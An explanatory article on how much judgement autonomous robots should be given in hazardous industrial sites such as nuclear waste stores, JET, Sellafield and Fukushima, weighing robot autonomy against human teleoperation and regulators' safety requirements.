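# Delegating judgement to autonomous robots in hazardous industrial environments

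## What it means to give a robot judgement

Companies that run nuclear waste stores, offshore platforms and mines use robots to inspect equipment, take samples and sort waste in places that are dangerous for people. Many of these robots only follow instructions, which a person gives moment by moment or programmes in advance. Engineers can also build robots that choose some of their own actions. Regulators, site operators and researchers disagree about how much such a robot should decide for itself, including what to do first, what to leave undone and when to turn back.

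Suppose a wheeled robot is surveying a store of radioactive waste. Its operator has given it 40 points at which to measure radiation and photograph the drums. After it has visited 31 of them, its thermal camera detects unexpected heat some way off the planned route. The radio link has dropped, so the robot cannot ask what the heat is or whether anyone already knows about it. It can finish the survey, investigate the heat, or return to the entrance with the data it has collected.

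A sensible person could defend any of these choices. The heat may come from a drum whose contents have begun to react, in which case an hour's delay matters, or from a light fitting or a camera fault. Going to look means leaving a route that somebody checked for obstacles. Finishing the survey completes the robot's task but delays reporting the heat. Returning allows the heat to be reported soonest but leaves nine points for another entry.

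### Teleoperation, automation, autonomy, judgement

Under teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance, and that person alone faces the dilemma. *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics* (Luckcuck, 2019) reports on a workshop that brought UK nuclear operators together with their regulator, and two of the operators' machines work mainly or wholly this way. MASCOT is a pair of robotic arms for maintaining the inside of the JET fusion reactor while residual radiation still keeps people out. The arms copy the movements of a second pair that the operator moves by hand, and the operator feels some of the force on the grippers. The Atomic Weapons Establishment's robotic arm, which handles radioactive material inside a sealed box, is entirely remote-controlled. A purely teleoperated robot in the waste store would face no dilemma at point 31, because it would stand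 still until the radio came back.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes automation from autonomy in a footnote. It defines automation as acting on a specific task according to rules fixed in advance, and gives the example of a reactor protection system, which acts when measurements in the plant pass set limits. It defines autonomy as a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service. The distinction doesn't depend on how important the task is, since a reactor protection system does a very important job and still counts as automation.

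Suppose the waste-store robot has one rule for a lost link, which is to retrace its path to the entrance. This is automation. The rule determines what the robot does at point 31 but takes no account of the heat, because whoever wrote it was thinking about radio contact.

The distinction between automation and autonomy is somewhat less clear in real systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands safely after a failure such as loss of signal. The paper calls this an autonomous return-to-home, but the trigger and destination are fixed, which looks like automation in the regulators' sense. The drone would need autonomy to get home past an obstacle that was not there on the way in.

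Judgement is narrower than autonomy. It means choosing between options when the operator's advance instructions do not settle the choice. A robot that steers round a fallen ladder on its way to point 32 is responding to something nobody planned for, but its instructions still set its goal. The heat is a harder case. If the operator told the robot to survey 40 points and also to report anything unusual, those two instructions conflict when the radio is down, and something has to rank them.

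A laser cutter at the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory, also described in Luckcuck's report, shows the same division on a small scale. In its semi-autonomous mode, the operator picks where a cut starts and ends, the system plans the path between, and the operator can watch a virtual run before the real one. The machine works out how to cut, while the operator still decides what to cut. Luckcuck mentions a possible next step in which the system would pick the start and end points too. People argue about this kind of step, where the machine begins to decide what to do as well as how to do it.

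Luckcuck stresses that an autonomous system can choose only among the actions its designers built into it. A robot floor cleaner may decide to recharge before it does the next room, but it cannot give up cleaning and go exploring. But Luckcuck also compares the problem to learning to drive, where almost every available action could be unsafe and the skill lies in taking each one only when it is safe. Designers specified all three of the waste-store robot's options, and choosing the wrong one at the wrong moment could still do harm.

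A robot can also exercise judgement without machine learning. The three regulators use "AI" for technologies that learn from data, and they allow that a system may be autonomous without it. Some decision software follows explicit rules that people can read and check (rule-based reasoning). Other software, such as an image classifier, gets its behaviour from training data and is called a learned component. As a rough generalisation, Luckcuck says that methods needing more work up front to define the choices are more predictable, while methods that learn from data are more flexible but much less predictable. One robot can use both, for example a learned component to recognise drums and a set of rules to decide where to drive.

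### Adelard's four levels

Autonomy comes in degrees, and there are many scales for it. The one closest to this subject is the four-level scale proposed in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The right-hand column below applies the four levels to the waste store.

| Level | What the system does | The waste-store robot |
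|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information that operators may use in their own decisions | Shows the heat reading on the operator's screen |
| Advice | Suggests actions, which an operator must actively accept | Proposes a detour and waits |
| Limited control | Takes simple decisions of narrow scope, which an operator can veto | Slows down and repeats the reading |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, probably with little oversight | Plans a new route towards the heat |

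Adelard places vehicles that plan their own routes from onboard sensor data under "full autonomy", so even a small robot's detour can belong there. This is because once a system can combine actions into sequences, nobody is likely to be able to list every sequence it might produce, let alone say which are safe. Adelard offers the levels as illustrations and accepts that one system may span several. The three regulators' paper uses a similar scale as one axis of a four-region model, with the seriousness of a failure as the other.

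The first three levels also assume that the robot is in contact with a person. If the radio link drops, the robot's information reaches nobody, its advice cannot be accepted, and nobody can veto its actions. A robot's level of autonomy therefore depends partly on its radio link. Designers who build for limited control have to decide what the robot does when it loses contact with its operator.

Adelard expects that, without significant progress in assuring AI components, full autonomy will in practice be limited to applications with no safety significance and those where outside constraints limit what the system can do, such as a robot in an enclosed space. Elsewhere, the report adds that the robot must be unable to cause a hazard within its region. This condition matters in a waste store, which is enclosed but full of drums. A light robot that carries only a camera might meet it, but one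 with an arm strong enough to move a drum probably would not.

### What these workplaces do to robots

Radiation is the obvious reason to keep people out of a waste store, but it also damages robots. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) deals with nuclear gloveboxes, the sealed boxes in which staff handle radioactive material through thick built-in gloves. The longer a robot stays near the material, the more likely its performance is to degrade. The waste can also contain unexpected hazards, such as sharp objects or higher levels of radiation, and a robot that fails completely becomes radioactive waste itself.

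People may also have to retrieve a failed robot. Participants in Luckcuck's workshop worried that this would expose them to the hazard the robot was meant to spare them, which might have worsened by then. This affects whether the detour in the waste store is worthwhile, because if the robot gets stuck beside the heat source, someone has to enter an aisle where something may be wrong, in addition to the cost of the robot. A robot is more likely to get stuck when its surroundings change. The inside of the JET reactor can warp under the heat and force of the plasma, so a system that navigates by an old map may plan a path into a wall.

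Mines and offshore platforms can contain explosive gas, which the robot itself may ignite. Farrell and colleagues list hazards for the mine-inspection drone that range from flying too close to a surface to fire or explosion. Flying into a wall above ground would only break the drone, but in a mine it could also cause an explosion.

Communications can also be a problem. *ASAP-MO* (2025) describes a mock nuclear inspection in which a team drove two ground robots from one base station, with lights in place of the radiation source. It lists delay and interference among the difficulties of such missions. Communications are worse in deep and abandoned mines. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) presents a design for a fleet of robots that would explore and drill without GPS or a wireless link, and concludes that all sensing, navigation and coordination must happen on board.

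Harsh conditions, including a bad communications link, make on-board decisions more valuable, but they can also make the equipment for those decisions harder to install. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes an industrial emergency in which responders wanted a ground robot to reach a valve in a building with a corrosive atmosphere. Limited bandwidth, a proprietary interface on the radio repeaters and the corrosive air together prevented them from adding sensors or research software, so they fell back on teleoperation through the manufacturer's own cameras. They rehearsed on a similar valve in another building, at a height of 1.5 metres, and found that the robot could reach it by raising itself on its flippers, at some risk of tipping over, which would have ended the mission.

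### The vocabulary of safety

British law makes whoever runs the site responsible for managing its risks. The government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* states the founding principle that "those who create risks are responsible for managing them". The organisation with this legal duty is called the dutyholder, which at a nuclear site is usually the company that holds the site licence.

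A nuclear licensee must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. (The glossary is part of a draft of ONR's new assessment principles. ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).) A safety case for the waste-store robot might include the claim that the robot cannot topple a drum, with its weight and top speed as evidence. A claim that the robot will choose well when it meets unexpected heat is harder to support, because a demonstration shows only how the robot behaved that day.

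The safety case also has to show that the dutyholder has reduced the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the dutyholder must keep adding protective measures until the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This reading goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A dutyholder cannot use a small budget as a reason to do less. In short, ONR asks what more the dutyholder could do and why it shouldn't do it. For familiar risks, following established good practice is often enough to answer both questions. For novel ones, ONR treats good practice as a starting point for a fuller argument.

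In the waste store, the dutyholder could also install a radio relay, fix heat sensors to the walls, or forbid detours altogether. Forbidding detours costs almost nothing, but it leaves the heat unexamined, and a worker may end up going in to find out what it is. ONR expects dutyholders to count every kind of risk, including any that a protective measure creates, so the robot with the least freedom is not automatically the best choice under ALARP.

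A safety function is an action a system must take to prevent or limit a particular harm, such as keeping a laser off the wall of its cell. A guard is a simple protective device that performs such a function independently of the robot's control system. Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England, gave Luckcuck's workshop the example of a "fuse curtain", which cuts power to a robotic laser cutter if the beam strays outside the safe cutting area. The curtain works the same way whether the cause was a software fault, a bad plan or an operator's slip. This independence suits an industry where, Luckcuck found, most operators assume by default that the software will fail and base no safety claims on it.

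A guard can prevent a collision with a drum, but it doesn't help the robot decide whether to investigate the heat. Cutting the power works only if the robot can stay where it stopped without adding to the danger, a condition engineers call a safe state.

### Three positions

Much of the dispute concerns machines that are not yet in regular service. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which summarises a joint project by regulators and nuclear companies to work through two uses of AI, notes only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. The parties agree on sending robots in but disagree about what should happen at point 31.

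Some people would let robots decide, arguing that a robot on site that can sense the heat but has no radio contact is often better placed to choose than a distant person working from an old plan. Others would keep decisions with people. They argue that a robot should stop or come back when its instructions no longer cover the situation, so that the choice is made by someone who can weigh the consequences and answer for them. A third group would let the robot decide, but only within limits enforced by simpler, independent equipment, so that a bad choice wastes a trip instead of causing an accident.

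## The case for letting robots decide

People who want the waste-store robot to make its own choice at point 31 begin with the safety of the worker who would otherwise go in. A remotely controlled robot also spares that worker the hazard, but it needs a good link and a skilled operator, and a site may lack either. Even a robot's entry uses resources, and the robot should bring back more from each entry if it can change its plan when it finds something unexpected. Most people who make this argument build such robots or hope to use them, so it helps to read their trial results alongside their announcements.

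### Why remote control may not be enough

UK rules require operators to check radiation levels regularly in nuclear buildings they are cleaning out, so people or robots have to keep going in. *Lessons learned* (Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, 2023) gives the interval as three to six months in one passage and a year in another. *Radiation Surveys in Active Nuclear Facilities with Heterogeneous Collaborative Mobile Robots* (2024) describes a University of Texas at Austin group's plan for a team of robots to check a working facility for alpha, beta and gamma radiation every night, with no human intervention. Few managers would send people round a contaminated building that often. The engineering firm AtkinsRéalis, which develops inspection robots with the Oxford Robotics Institute, told Tomorrow's World Today that it expects the robots to provide better data as well as make the work safer.

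Some evidence on lost links comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams sent robots underground to find objects such as mobile phones and dummies standing in for survivors. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the teams' own accounts. The winning team, CERBERUS, could not recover a four-legged robot that got stuck on an obstacle outside radio contact, and another team abandoned a robot in the same situation. A third team drove its robots with a ten-second delay. Cables caused problems too, as CERBERUS had one tangle during a mission. The Australian team CSIRO Data61 found autonomous navigation more reliable than teleoperation in difficult surroundings.

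Advocates conclude that a robot that may lose contact must be able to carry on alone. Mitchell and colleagues expect similar conditions in nuclear buildings, where thick lead shielding restricts radio in some rooms. But they attribute most of the strandings to navigation software that could not cope with the ground, and several teams had to take manual control to rescue their robots. Losing contact made these failures permanent but often did not cause them.

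The contest also showed how hard it is for one person to direct several robots. Its rules allowed each team one operator during a run. In some cases the robots reported possible finds 13 times a minute, more than the operator could handle. One team gave up on most of its stuck robots because the operator was too busy to free them, and a team that relied on teleoperation could not advance several robots at once. *ASAP-MO*, the mock nuclear inspection with two ground robots, addressed the same difficulty. It aimed to find out whether one operator or a small team could run a mission across indoor and outdoor areas. The paper also lists training operators in simulated environments among the main challenges of the response at Fukushima.

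This is evidence that one person's attention runs out quickly, which is slightly different from a shortage of qualified people. DARPA imposed the one-operator limit, but a nuclear site could add a second operator. Advocates reply that adding people does not scale. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites Boston Dynamics' figure that customers have more than 1,500 of its four-legged Spot robots. If each needed a driver whenever it moved, routine inspection would require a large workforce to watch corridors on screens.

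The remaining argument is that a robot able to act on its readings would gather more useful evidence on the same visit. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a conventional inspection robot as one that repeats a planned route and records data for people to interpret later. If a gauge reading were abnormal, a robot that could act on it might view the gauge from a second position, inspect the connected valve and include the supporting evidence in its report. In the waste store, such a robot would return with a close-up of the heat source, while a conventional one would return with a thermal image showing a warm patch at the edge.

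Parts of this already exist. Boston Dynamics has built a Google model, Gemini Robotics-ER, into Spot's inspection software to read gauges and interpret site conditions. Google also reports a demonstration in which a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, controls a real Spot after practising the task in a simulation it built. Reading a gauge is still some way short of deciding how to respond, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* presents the rest as something a future system could do. Such a system would also need a lasting model of the site that it updates on every round.

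### Thirty-five days at JET

The most detailed record of a robot working alone at a nuclear site comes from the torus hall at JET, which houses the fusion reactor. *AutoInspect* describes a trial there from 21 February to 27 March 2024. Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues fitted a Spot robot with a laser scanner, visual and thermal cameras and a gamma detector, and ran it with their own software, also called AutoInspect. Twice a day, at 11:00 and 15:00, the robot left its charging station, visited seven inspection points and returned. It took ordinary photographs at two points and thermal images at three, and recorded gamma radiation for a minute at each of the other two.

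The robot ran 81 missions and completed 571 of 653 inspection actions, or 87%. Most of the failures came from eight missions that failed outright, four of them because the team had disabled the robot's movement for a planned weekend stoppage. The longest stretch without a significant human intervention was 15 days. People intervened 16 times, but ten of these interventions were minor, such as editing the map or asking for an extra mission. The robot averaged 140 hours between the remaining interventions, compared with 78 hours in an earlier 49-day trial at a robotics test building on the same site.

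The robot spent only 19 and a half hours of the 35 days on missions, a little over 2%. That is still a lot of inspection to do without anyone driving the robot, and much of the achievement is that it was ready for each scheduled mission. The earlier trial had revealed a fault in the software that tracks the robot's position. The fault appeared only after long running, when the processor overheated and slowed down, so an afternoon's demonstration would probably have missed it.

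The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which runs the site, calls the robot "fully autonomous" in its announcement, *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*. According to World Nuclear News' *Autonomous robot completes 35-day trial inspecting JET*, the aim was to show that a robot could do part of a fusion plant's maintenance without humans making the decisions. The software's design suggests that "fully autonomous" is too broad a description.

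| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Where to inspect, with which sensor, and when | People, in a schedule they could edit while the robot was running |
| Which way to walk | The robot, by finding the shortest path through its map |
| What to do about a blocked path | The robot, by trying again or looking for another route |
| When to recharge | A fixed rule: if the battery is low, hold all other missions and go to the nearest charger |
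| Whether to continue after a failed task | A setting that people choose in advance |
| What to do about an unusual reading | People, once they had the data |

Finding another route is autonomy in the three regulators' sense, and it worked well. Excluding the stretch leaving the charging station, the robot failed 160 times to get from one point on its map to the next, and automatic retries resolved the failures on all but one stretch. None of this is judgement, because the robot never had to choose between two things it had been told to do. The software's closest equivalent to the waste-store problem is the choice between finishing and abandoning a mission after a failure, which the engineers make beforehand.

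The software can also start a mission when a specified condition occurs, as it does when the battery is low. An engineer could presumably use this to send the robot towards any heat above a set temperature. The robot would then investigate at point 31, but only because the engineer had already decided that investigating heat takes priority over the survey.

People also had to keep making decisions during the trial. Construction and maintenance work continued around the robot, so operators regularly connected to the system to adjust the schedule by hand. These connections caused most of the serious trouble. All five complete restarts came from a fault in the monitoring program that sometimes shut everything down when operators reconnected. An advocate can fairly say that the core navigation software caused none of the interventions, but the operators were connecting because the robot could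 not work out for itself how the building work should change its plans.

Some of the most useful data came from repeated observations. Thermal images from three missions tracked a reactor component as it cooled over 24 hours, giving the plant's operators information that did not depend on fixed instruments. Staniaszek and colleagues also compared 60 photographs of the same electronics board and found that the robot's aim varied by less than 5% of the picture's size on average. Slow changes are easier to spot when the view stays the same. A robot that left its route whenever something looked interesting would leave more gaps in the series, unless it went back and completed its round.

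The hall was hazardous after two rounds of high-powered experiments with deuterium and tritium, but people were still working in it. New Energy World's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future nuclear maintenance* (2024) reports that the robot had to avoid decommissioning staff, and that its data let the team assess whether robots could replace human inspections. Staniaszek and colleagues measured the robot's reliability but give no figure for any radiation dose it spared workers.

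### A team of robots in Cumbria

An earlier trial used a wider variety of robots but gave them less independence. Researchers from Manchester, Glasgow and two other institutions ran it in 2022 at RAICo1, a mock-up nuclear facility in Cumbria, according to ASCE (2024). Mitchell and colleagues describe it in the paper that also reviews the DARPA contest. The team used wheeled robots, a small drone, a Spot with an arm and a separate robotic arm to inspect an area where a waste drum appeared to be leaking. They made the simulated leak from a solution of Epsom bath salts and simulated the gamma readings so that nobody working there would receive a dose.

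Two wheeled robots first mapped the area to find what had changed since the building plans were drawn. The drone then sent live pictures to the operator, who spotted the puddle and marked it on a digital model of the building. The operator entered points for a third wheeled robot, CARMA, which planned its own path around the drum and measured radiation as it went. Its radar could distinguish the salt solution from plain water and from dry concrete, which matters because wheels can spread wet contamination around a building.

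CARMA could measure radiation near the floor but not higher up, so the operator sent in Spot. It walked by itself to a station where the robotic arm gave it a hand-held gamma sensor. A person then teleoperated Spot to the puddle, where it took readings up to a height of about 1.2 metres, and drove it back.

In this mission, people chose which robot to send, recognised the hazard and decided that it needed a closer look. Between those decisions, the robots planned paths and collected data. The University of Glasgow's *SMuRFs could help make nuclear decommissioning work safer* (2023) quotes Paul Baniqued, a joint lead author, comparing the control screen to a strategy video game, where one player directs many units. Such a screen is a good way to let one operator manage several robots, because it makes the operator's decisions easier.

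The trial did run into the communications problem. RAICo1 had several fixed wireless routers, but faults in the link sometimes prevented the team from starting a robot's mission. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the robots do more processing on board and report back when something interesting happens. They also suggest improving the link, for example by having one of the robots carry a portable 5G network into the room. Where a portable network works, it weakens the argument that poor radio contact forces people to hand decisions over to robots.

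### Offshore and in explosive gas

Oil and gas companies have similar reasons for wanting robots to inspect platforms. The AutoInspect team ran its first fully autonomous mission in October 2021 on a mock oil rig at a firefighters' training ground, where Spot climbed the stairs. A mock rig tests whether the robot can get around, but not whether it can work safely in flammable gas. Staniaszek and colleagues also cite work with another four-legged robot, ANYmal, on a real offshore platform, though the platform housed high-voltage electrical equipment.

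Mitchell and colleagues point out that some robots do not comply with ATEX, the European rules for equipment in explosive atmospheres, and so cannot enter certain areas. Better decision-making cannot change this, because compliance depends on whether the robot's motors, battery and sensors could ignite the gas. Explosive zones can also make it harder to let a robot choose its own route, since a detour that would be sensible elsewhere might take an uncertified robot into an area it must never enter. AutoInspect lets people exclude parts of the map from navigation, which would keep the robot's routes within the permitted areas as long as somebody had marked them correctly.

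### Fukushima

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan contain 880 tons of debris from the 2011 accident, according to Ida (2026) in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*. The radiation in some areas of the plant is too strong for people, so robots have to do any work there.

So far people have mostly controlled those machines from a distance. The Russian-language article *Японская компания создаёт ИИ-роботов для работы в самых опасных зонах АЭС «Фукусима-1»* (2026) describes how a local company, BeABLE, dismantled an exhaust stack about 120 metres tall by remote control in 2019 and 2020. The company had little experience of such work and had to develop its own cutting equipment. Wind and vibration caused problems, and its engineers modified the system repeatedly until they finished the job.

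In August 2025 the plant's owner, TEPCO, sent two remote-controlled robots into a reactor building to measure radiation (The Star, *Robots deployed for Fukushima radioactive debris removal*, 2025). *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (The Japan News, 2026) describes TEPCO's plan to use a remotely operated arm that extends about 22 metres to photograph the inside of reactor No. 2 and then collect small amounts of debris.

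The Japanese government and TEPCO now want robots that control themselves. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of a Nikkei newspaper report, says they plan to set up a consortium with companies and universities before the end of 2026 to work on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls a robot autonomously. The candidates include drones to survey the buildings, robots to collect data and arms to cut and remove pipes. Japan's economy ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. TEPCO intends to start large-scale debris removal at reactor No. 3 in fiscal 2037, but first somebody has to survey the building and clear the way for the equipment.

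BeABLE is building a factory near the plant, due to open in March 2027, where it will develop large robots and test autonomous control. Kufusha (2026), a robotics company that trains robots partly by trial and error, has announced a decommissioning project with partners that include a University of Tokyo laboratory for flying robots and robot swarms. These plans and investments show that the people responsible for the clean-up expect autonomy to help. The work on the stack, however, showed that remote control can succeed when engineers have time to change the equipment between attempts.

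### What judgement adds to having a robot there

Protection from radiation comes almost entirely from sending a machine in place of a person. A teleoperated arm keeps its operator out of the hazard just as surely as an autonomous one does. Autonomy can add to this benefit by making frequent inspections practical, as in the Texas group's plan for nightly surveys, but a robot can survey a fixed route without ranking one task above another.

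Much the same is true of scarce operators. The 81 missions at JET are good evidence that a site can run routine inspections without a driver while people still set every priority. Operators need to be available when something unusual turns up. If that happens rarely, one person might look after many robots, and letting the robots set priorities would save little more of that person's time. A site where surprises are common would gain more, though a bad choice is also more likely to matter there.

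The case for letting a robot use judgement is stronger when communications fail, but only in some circumstances. AutoInspect runs entirely on a computer that the robot carries and needs a connection only to receive commands, so a broken link need not stop it from finishing its round. Judgement becomes useful when the robot finds something its instructions don't cover, cannot reach anyone for new ones, and waiting would make the outcome worse.

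How much it would lose depends largely on when the next visit is. At JET, anything missed on the 11:00 round could be checked on the next round four hours later, or sooner if operators requested an extra mission. After the 15:00 round, the gap was 20 hours. Either delay is probably acceptable for a slowly cooling component. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* says inspection suits current AI models partly because it tolerates delay. If a job can wait for a slow model, it can often wait for a person too, provided the robot can contact one.

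In a damaged reactor or a deep mine, the next entry may be months away or may never happen, so a robot that leaves an unexpected finding unexamined may waste the only chance to examine it. This is the best argument for letting robots decide, but it has the least evidence behind it. Neither the JET trial nor the Cumbrian one compared a robot that could change its priorities with one that kept to its instructions. To measure the benefit of judgement, researchers would have to send both kinds of robot through the same site, with the same surprises and the same broken communications link, and record what each brought back and how often each got stuck.

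## The case for keeping decisions with people

People who would keep decisions with a human operator think advocates of autonomy should have to compare it with teleoperation before any site changes its practice. Teleoperation already takes the worker out of danger, so a site that also lets the robot make decisions adds the risk that it will choose badly. The site therefore needs a further benefit to justify that risk, such as lower costs or work that nobody could do by remote control. Keeping a person in charge also makes it easier to establish who is responsible for a bad decision.

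Supporters of this view think the waste-store robot should stop or come back at point 31 and let its operator decide what to do about the heat. They accept the delay because the operator may know things the robot does not, such as what is in the drums or whether an electrician was in the building that morning.

The UK's target for nuclear clean-up is consistent with keeping decisions with people. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for the country's oldest nuclear sites, wants to halve the decommissioning work that people do in hazardous environments by 2030, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *RAICo Suppliers Event* (2023). An hour of teleoperation counts towards that target as much as an hour of autonomous work.

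Paul Lupton, an operator at Sellafield, gives a similar reason for welcoming robots. Sellafield uses Spot to inspect and clean radioactive cells that workers would otherwise enter in air-fed suits. "It's about us being taken out of harm's way," he says in Operations Engineer's *Rise of the robots* (2024), though he misses the hard work.

Much of the support for keeping decisions with people comes from the equipment that sites choose to build and from regulators' advice on new technology. Some organisations that build remote-controlled equipment are also funding autonomous systems.

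### Swabbing at Sellafield

Sellafield's health physics team, which monitors radiation, takes hundreds of swabs a day in contaminated areas. Staff rub paper filters over surfaces, and the results guide decommissioning plans and help the site comply with safety rules. In a trial announced in February 2026, an operator controlled a Spot robot to take the swabs. The equipment came from the Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo), a partnership of nuclear organisations and the University of Manchester.

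Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a system in which an operator controls Spot's arm by moving a haptic controller, a handle that provides touch feedback. Software converts the hand's movements into commands for the arm in real time, and a specially shaped tool on the arm rubs the surface. In the trial, Spot entered a restricted area containing radioactive material, inspected a mock spill and brought back a sample of the blue chalk used to simulate contamination.

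The trial shows that someone at a distance can take a swab in a real radioactive area. Sellafield Ltd concludes that people may be able to do the work remotely without compromising accuracy or safety, but it reports neither a comparison with swabs taken by hand nor how long the task took. The comparison matters because a light rub on a dirty surface can give the same reading as a firm rub on a cleaner one. Deon Bulman, who leads the site's programme for remotely operated equipment, credits the force feedback with reducing task time but gives no figure.

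### Sorting debris at Oldbury

Oldbury, a former nuclear power station in South Gloucestershire, stores fuel element debris, the material that once housed the nuclear fuel. Staff removed this material so that the fuel could go to Sellafield for reprocessing, and workers must now retrieve and sort it. They currently wear full protective equipment and reach over thick protective walls with gripping tools, according to Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste*.

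Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), which runs the site, is working with RAICo to test remotely operated arms for this job. The arm copies the operator's hand movements, and the operator feels resistance when the gripper closes on an object. Varun Kumar, a robotics engineer at RAICo, told Tomorrow's World Today that such projects should let operators do skilled sorting from a safe distance. The projects could also open the work to people who cannot work in restrictive environments. The trial is still under way, so it shows only that NRS considers remote sorting worth testing.

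NRS is leading the Auto-SAS project, which aims to identify, categorise and sort mixed radioactive waste autonomously. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has committed up to £9.5 million to it over four years, and testing should begin around mid-2027. Its sponsors say a machine that could separate mixed waste would save money, since some of it now goes to expensive disposal routes only because it is hard to separate.

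Of the two projects, NRS intends the autonomous system for the more complex waste. This is slightly awkward for supporters of human control, who might expect people to keep the harder sorting. The difficulty may lie more in separating the pieces than in deciding what they are. If so, a better remote-controlled arm might also solve it, and NRS will learn more by testing both systems on the same waste than by testing each on different waste.

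### What experienced workers notice

An experienced worker knows things that are not in the instructions. Someone who has swabbed the same building for ten years might check under a particular valve because the floor there looks recently wiped. The same person would probably leave out most of these signs if asked to list them all. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know and use but cannot fully put into words.

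Sellafield Ltd describes the motion of a swab as complex and non-linear. In the swabbing trial, the robot reproduced this motion by following an operator's hand, so nobody had to write it down as a set of instructions. Choosing what to swab, however, depends on a different kind of knowledge from this manual skill.

Several million old nuclear waste containers must be cut open and their contents sorted, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Some hold items with different levels of contamination, and sometimes nobody knows what is inside. Adequate sorting rules are hard to write for unknown objects, but an experienced sorter may recognise equipment from a plant that closed decades ago.

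Tacit knowledge is a weaker argument for keeping decisions with a remote operator than with a worker on the spot. A remote operator sees what the cameras show and may miss a smell, a vibration or a change in the sound of a fan. Force feedback restores some of the sense of touch, but the rest of this sensory information is lost under teleoperation, just as it is under autonomy.

Workers sometimes depart from a procedure because they can see it no longer fits the situation. In 1988 fire broke out on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The emergency procedure told the crew to gather in the accommodation block and wait for evacuation, but smoke and flames kept helicopters from landing. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that many of those who waited died from the smoke. Most of the 61 survivors had made their own way off the platform.

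Other departures from approved procedures have killed people. At a fuel-processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999, workers mixed a uranium solution in steel buckets and poured it into a wide tank instead of the narrow vessel that the approved process required. The vessel's shape would have prevented the nuclear chain reaction that started in the tank and killed two of the workers. Their employer had already replaced part of the approved process with its own unapproved manual, and had given them little training on the danger.

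The crew on Piper Alpha could see why their instructions had stopped making sense, whereas the workers at Tokaimura did not understand what the rule was protecting them from. This suggests keeping decisions with people who know the reasons for the rules, rather than with people in general. Two accidents are not enough to show how often it helps when workers depart from their instructions, or whether a robot would make fewer mistakes.

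### Software that is hard to analyse

Robots might learn unwritten skills from examples, but people would struggle to check what the robots had learned. For instance, a system that follows an operator's hand could also record the movements, and engineers could use the recordings to train a component.

In their 2024 paper, the three nuclear regulators describe many modern AI systems as black boxes, because users get little information about how inputs lead to outputs. They contrast this with a reactor control room, where operators can memorise the logic circuits and readily notice when one malfunctions.

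The contrast matters because nuclear engineers analyse hazards by working out how each part can fail and then tracing the effects. If they do not know how a component can fail, they cannot start the analysis. The regulators also warn that a failure in an AI system may spread in unexpected ways. In 2024 they knew of no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail.

Testing can only partly show that a robot's judgement is reliable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written to advise the regulator, gives two reasons. A system that handles complex inputs would need too many tests to be feasible, and the output of a learned classifier can change abruptly between two similar inputs. For example, if a waste-store robot's heat-recognition software gives the right answer for drums at 40 and 45 degrees, it could still be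 wrong at 43.

A system can also create a hazard without an obvious safety role. The regulators imagine an AI system that studies maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and some of those shutdowns cause the reactor to shut down too, which puts extra demand on its protection systems. The AI controls nothing, so an engineer who looked only at what it was connected to could miss the danger.

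The objection that delegated judgement is opaque applies to learned components. It has much less force against rule-based reasoning, because anyone can read a rule that ranks heat above the survey. But such rules cover only what their writers thought of, so they leave out much of what experienced workers know. Training the robot on examples may capture more of that knowledge, but in a form that people cannot easily inspect. Supporters of human control would rather leave decisions to the workers who have this knowledge.

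### The simplest technology that will do the job

Nuclear engineers also generally prefer simple equipment. According to the three regulators, engineering standards call for the most appropriate technology for each application, kept as simple as possible so that people can analyse and understand how it may fail. AI may needlessly complicate an otherwise straightforward system.

For some applications the regulators go further, warning that an AI failure could do so much harm that a site would find it "very challenging" to make a case for using AI at all. They add that in some cases conventional equipment may be unable to prevent the consequences. This warning is weaker than a ban, because the paper sets out principles rather than requirements or formal guidance, and the regulators allow that engineers may in time develop ways to verify AI for such uses.

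The regulators also give an example that favours AI. If AI let a site remove workers from a hazardous glovebox process, the risk of the AI damaging the glovebox might be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. Designers would still need to plan for recovery after a failure.

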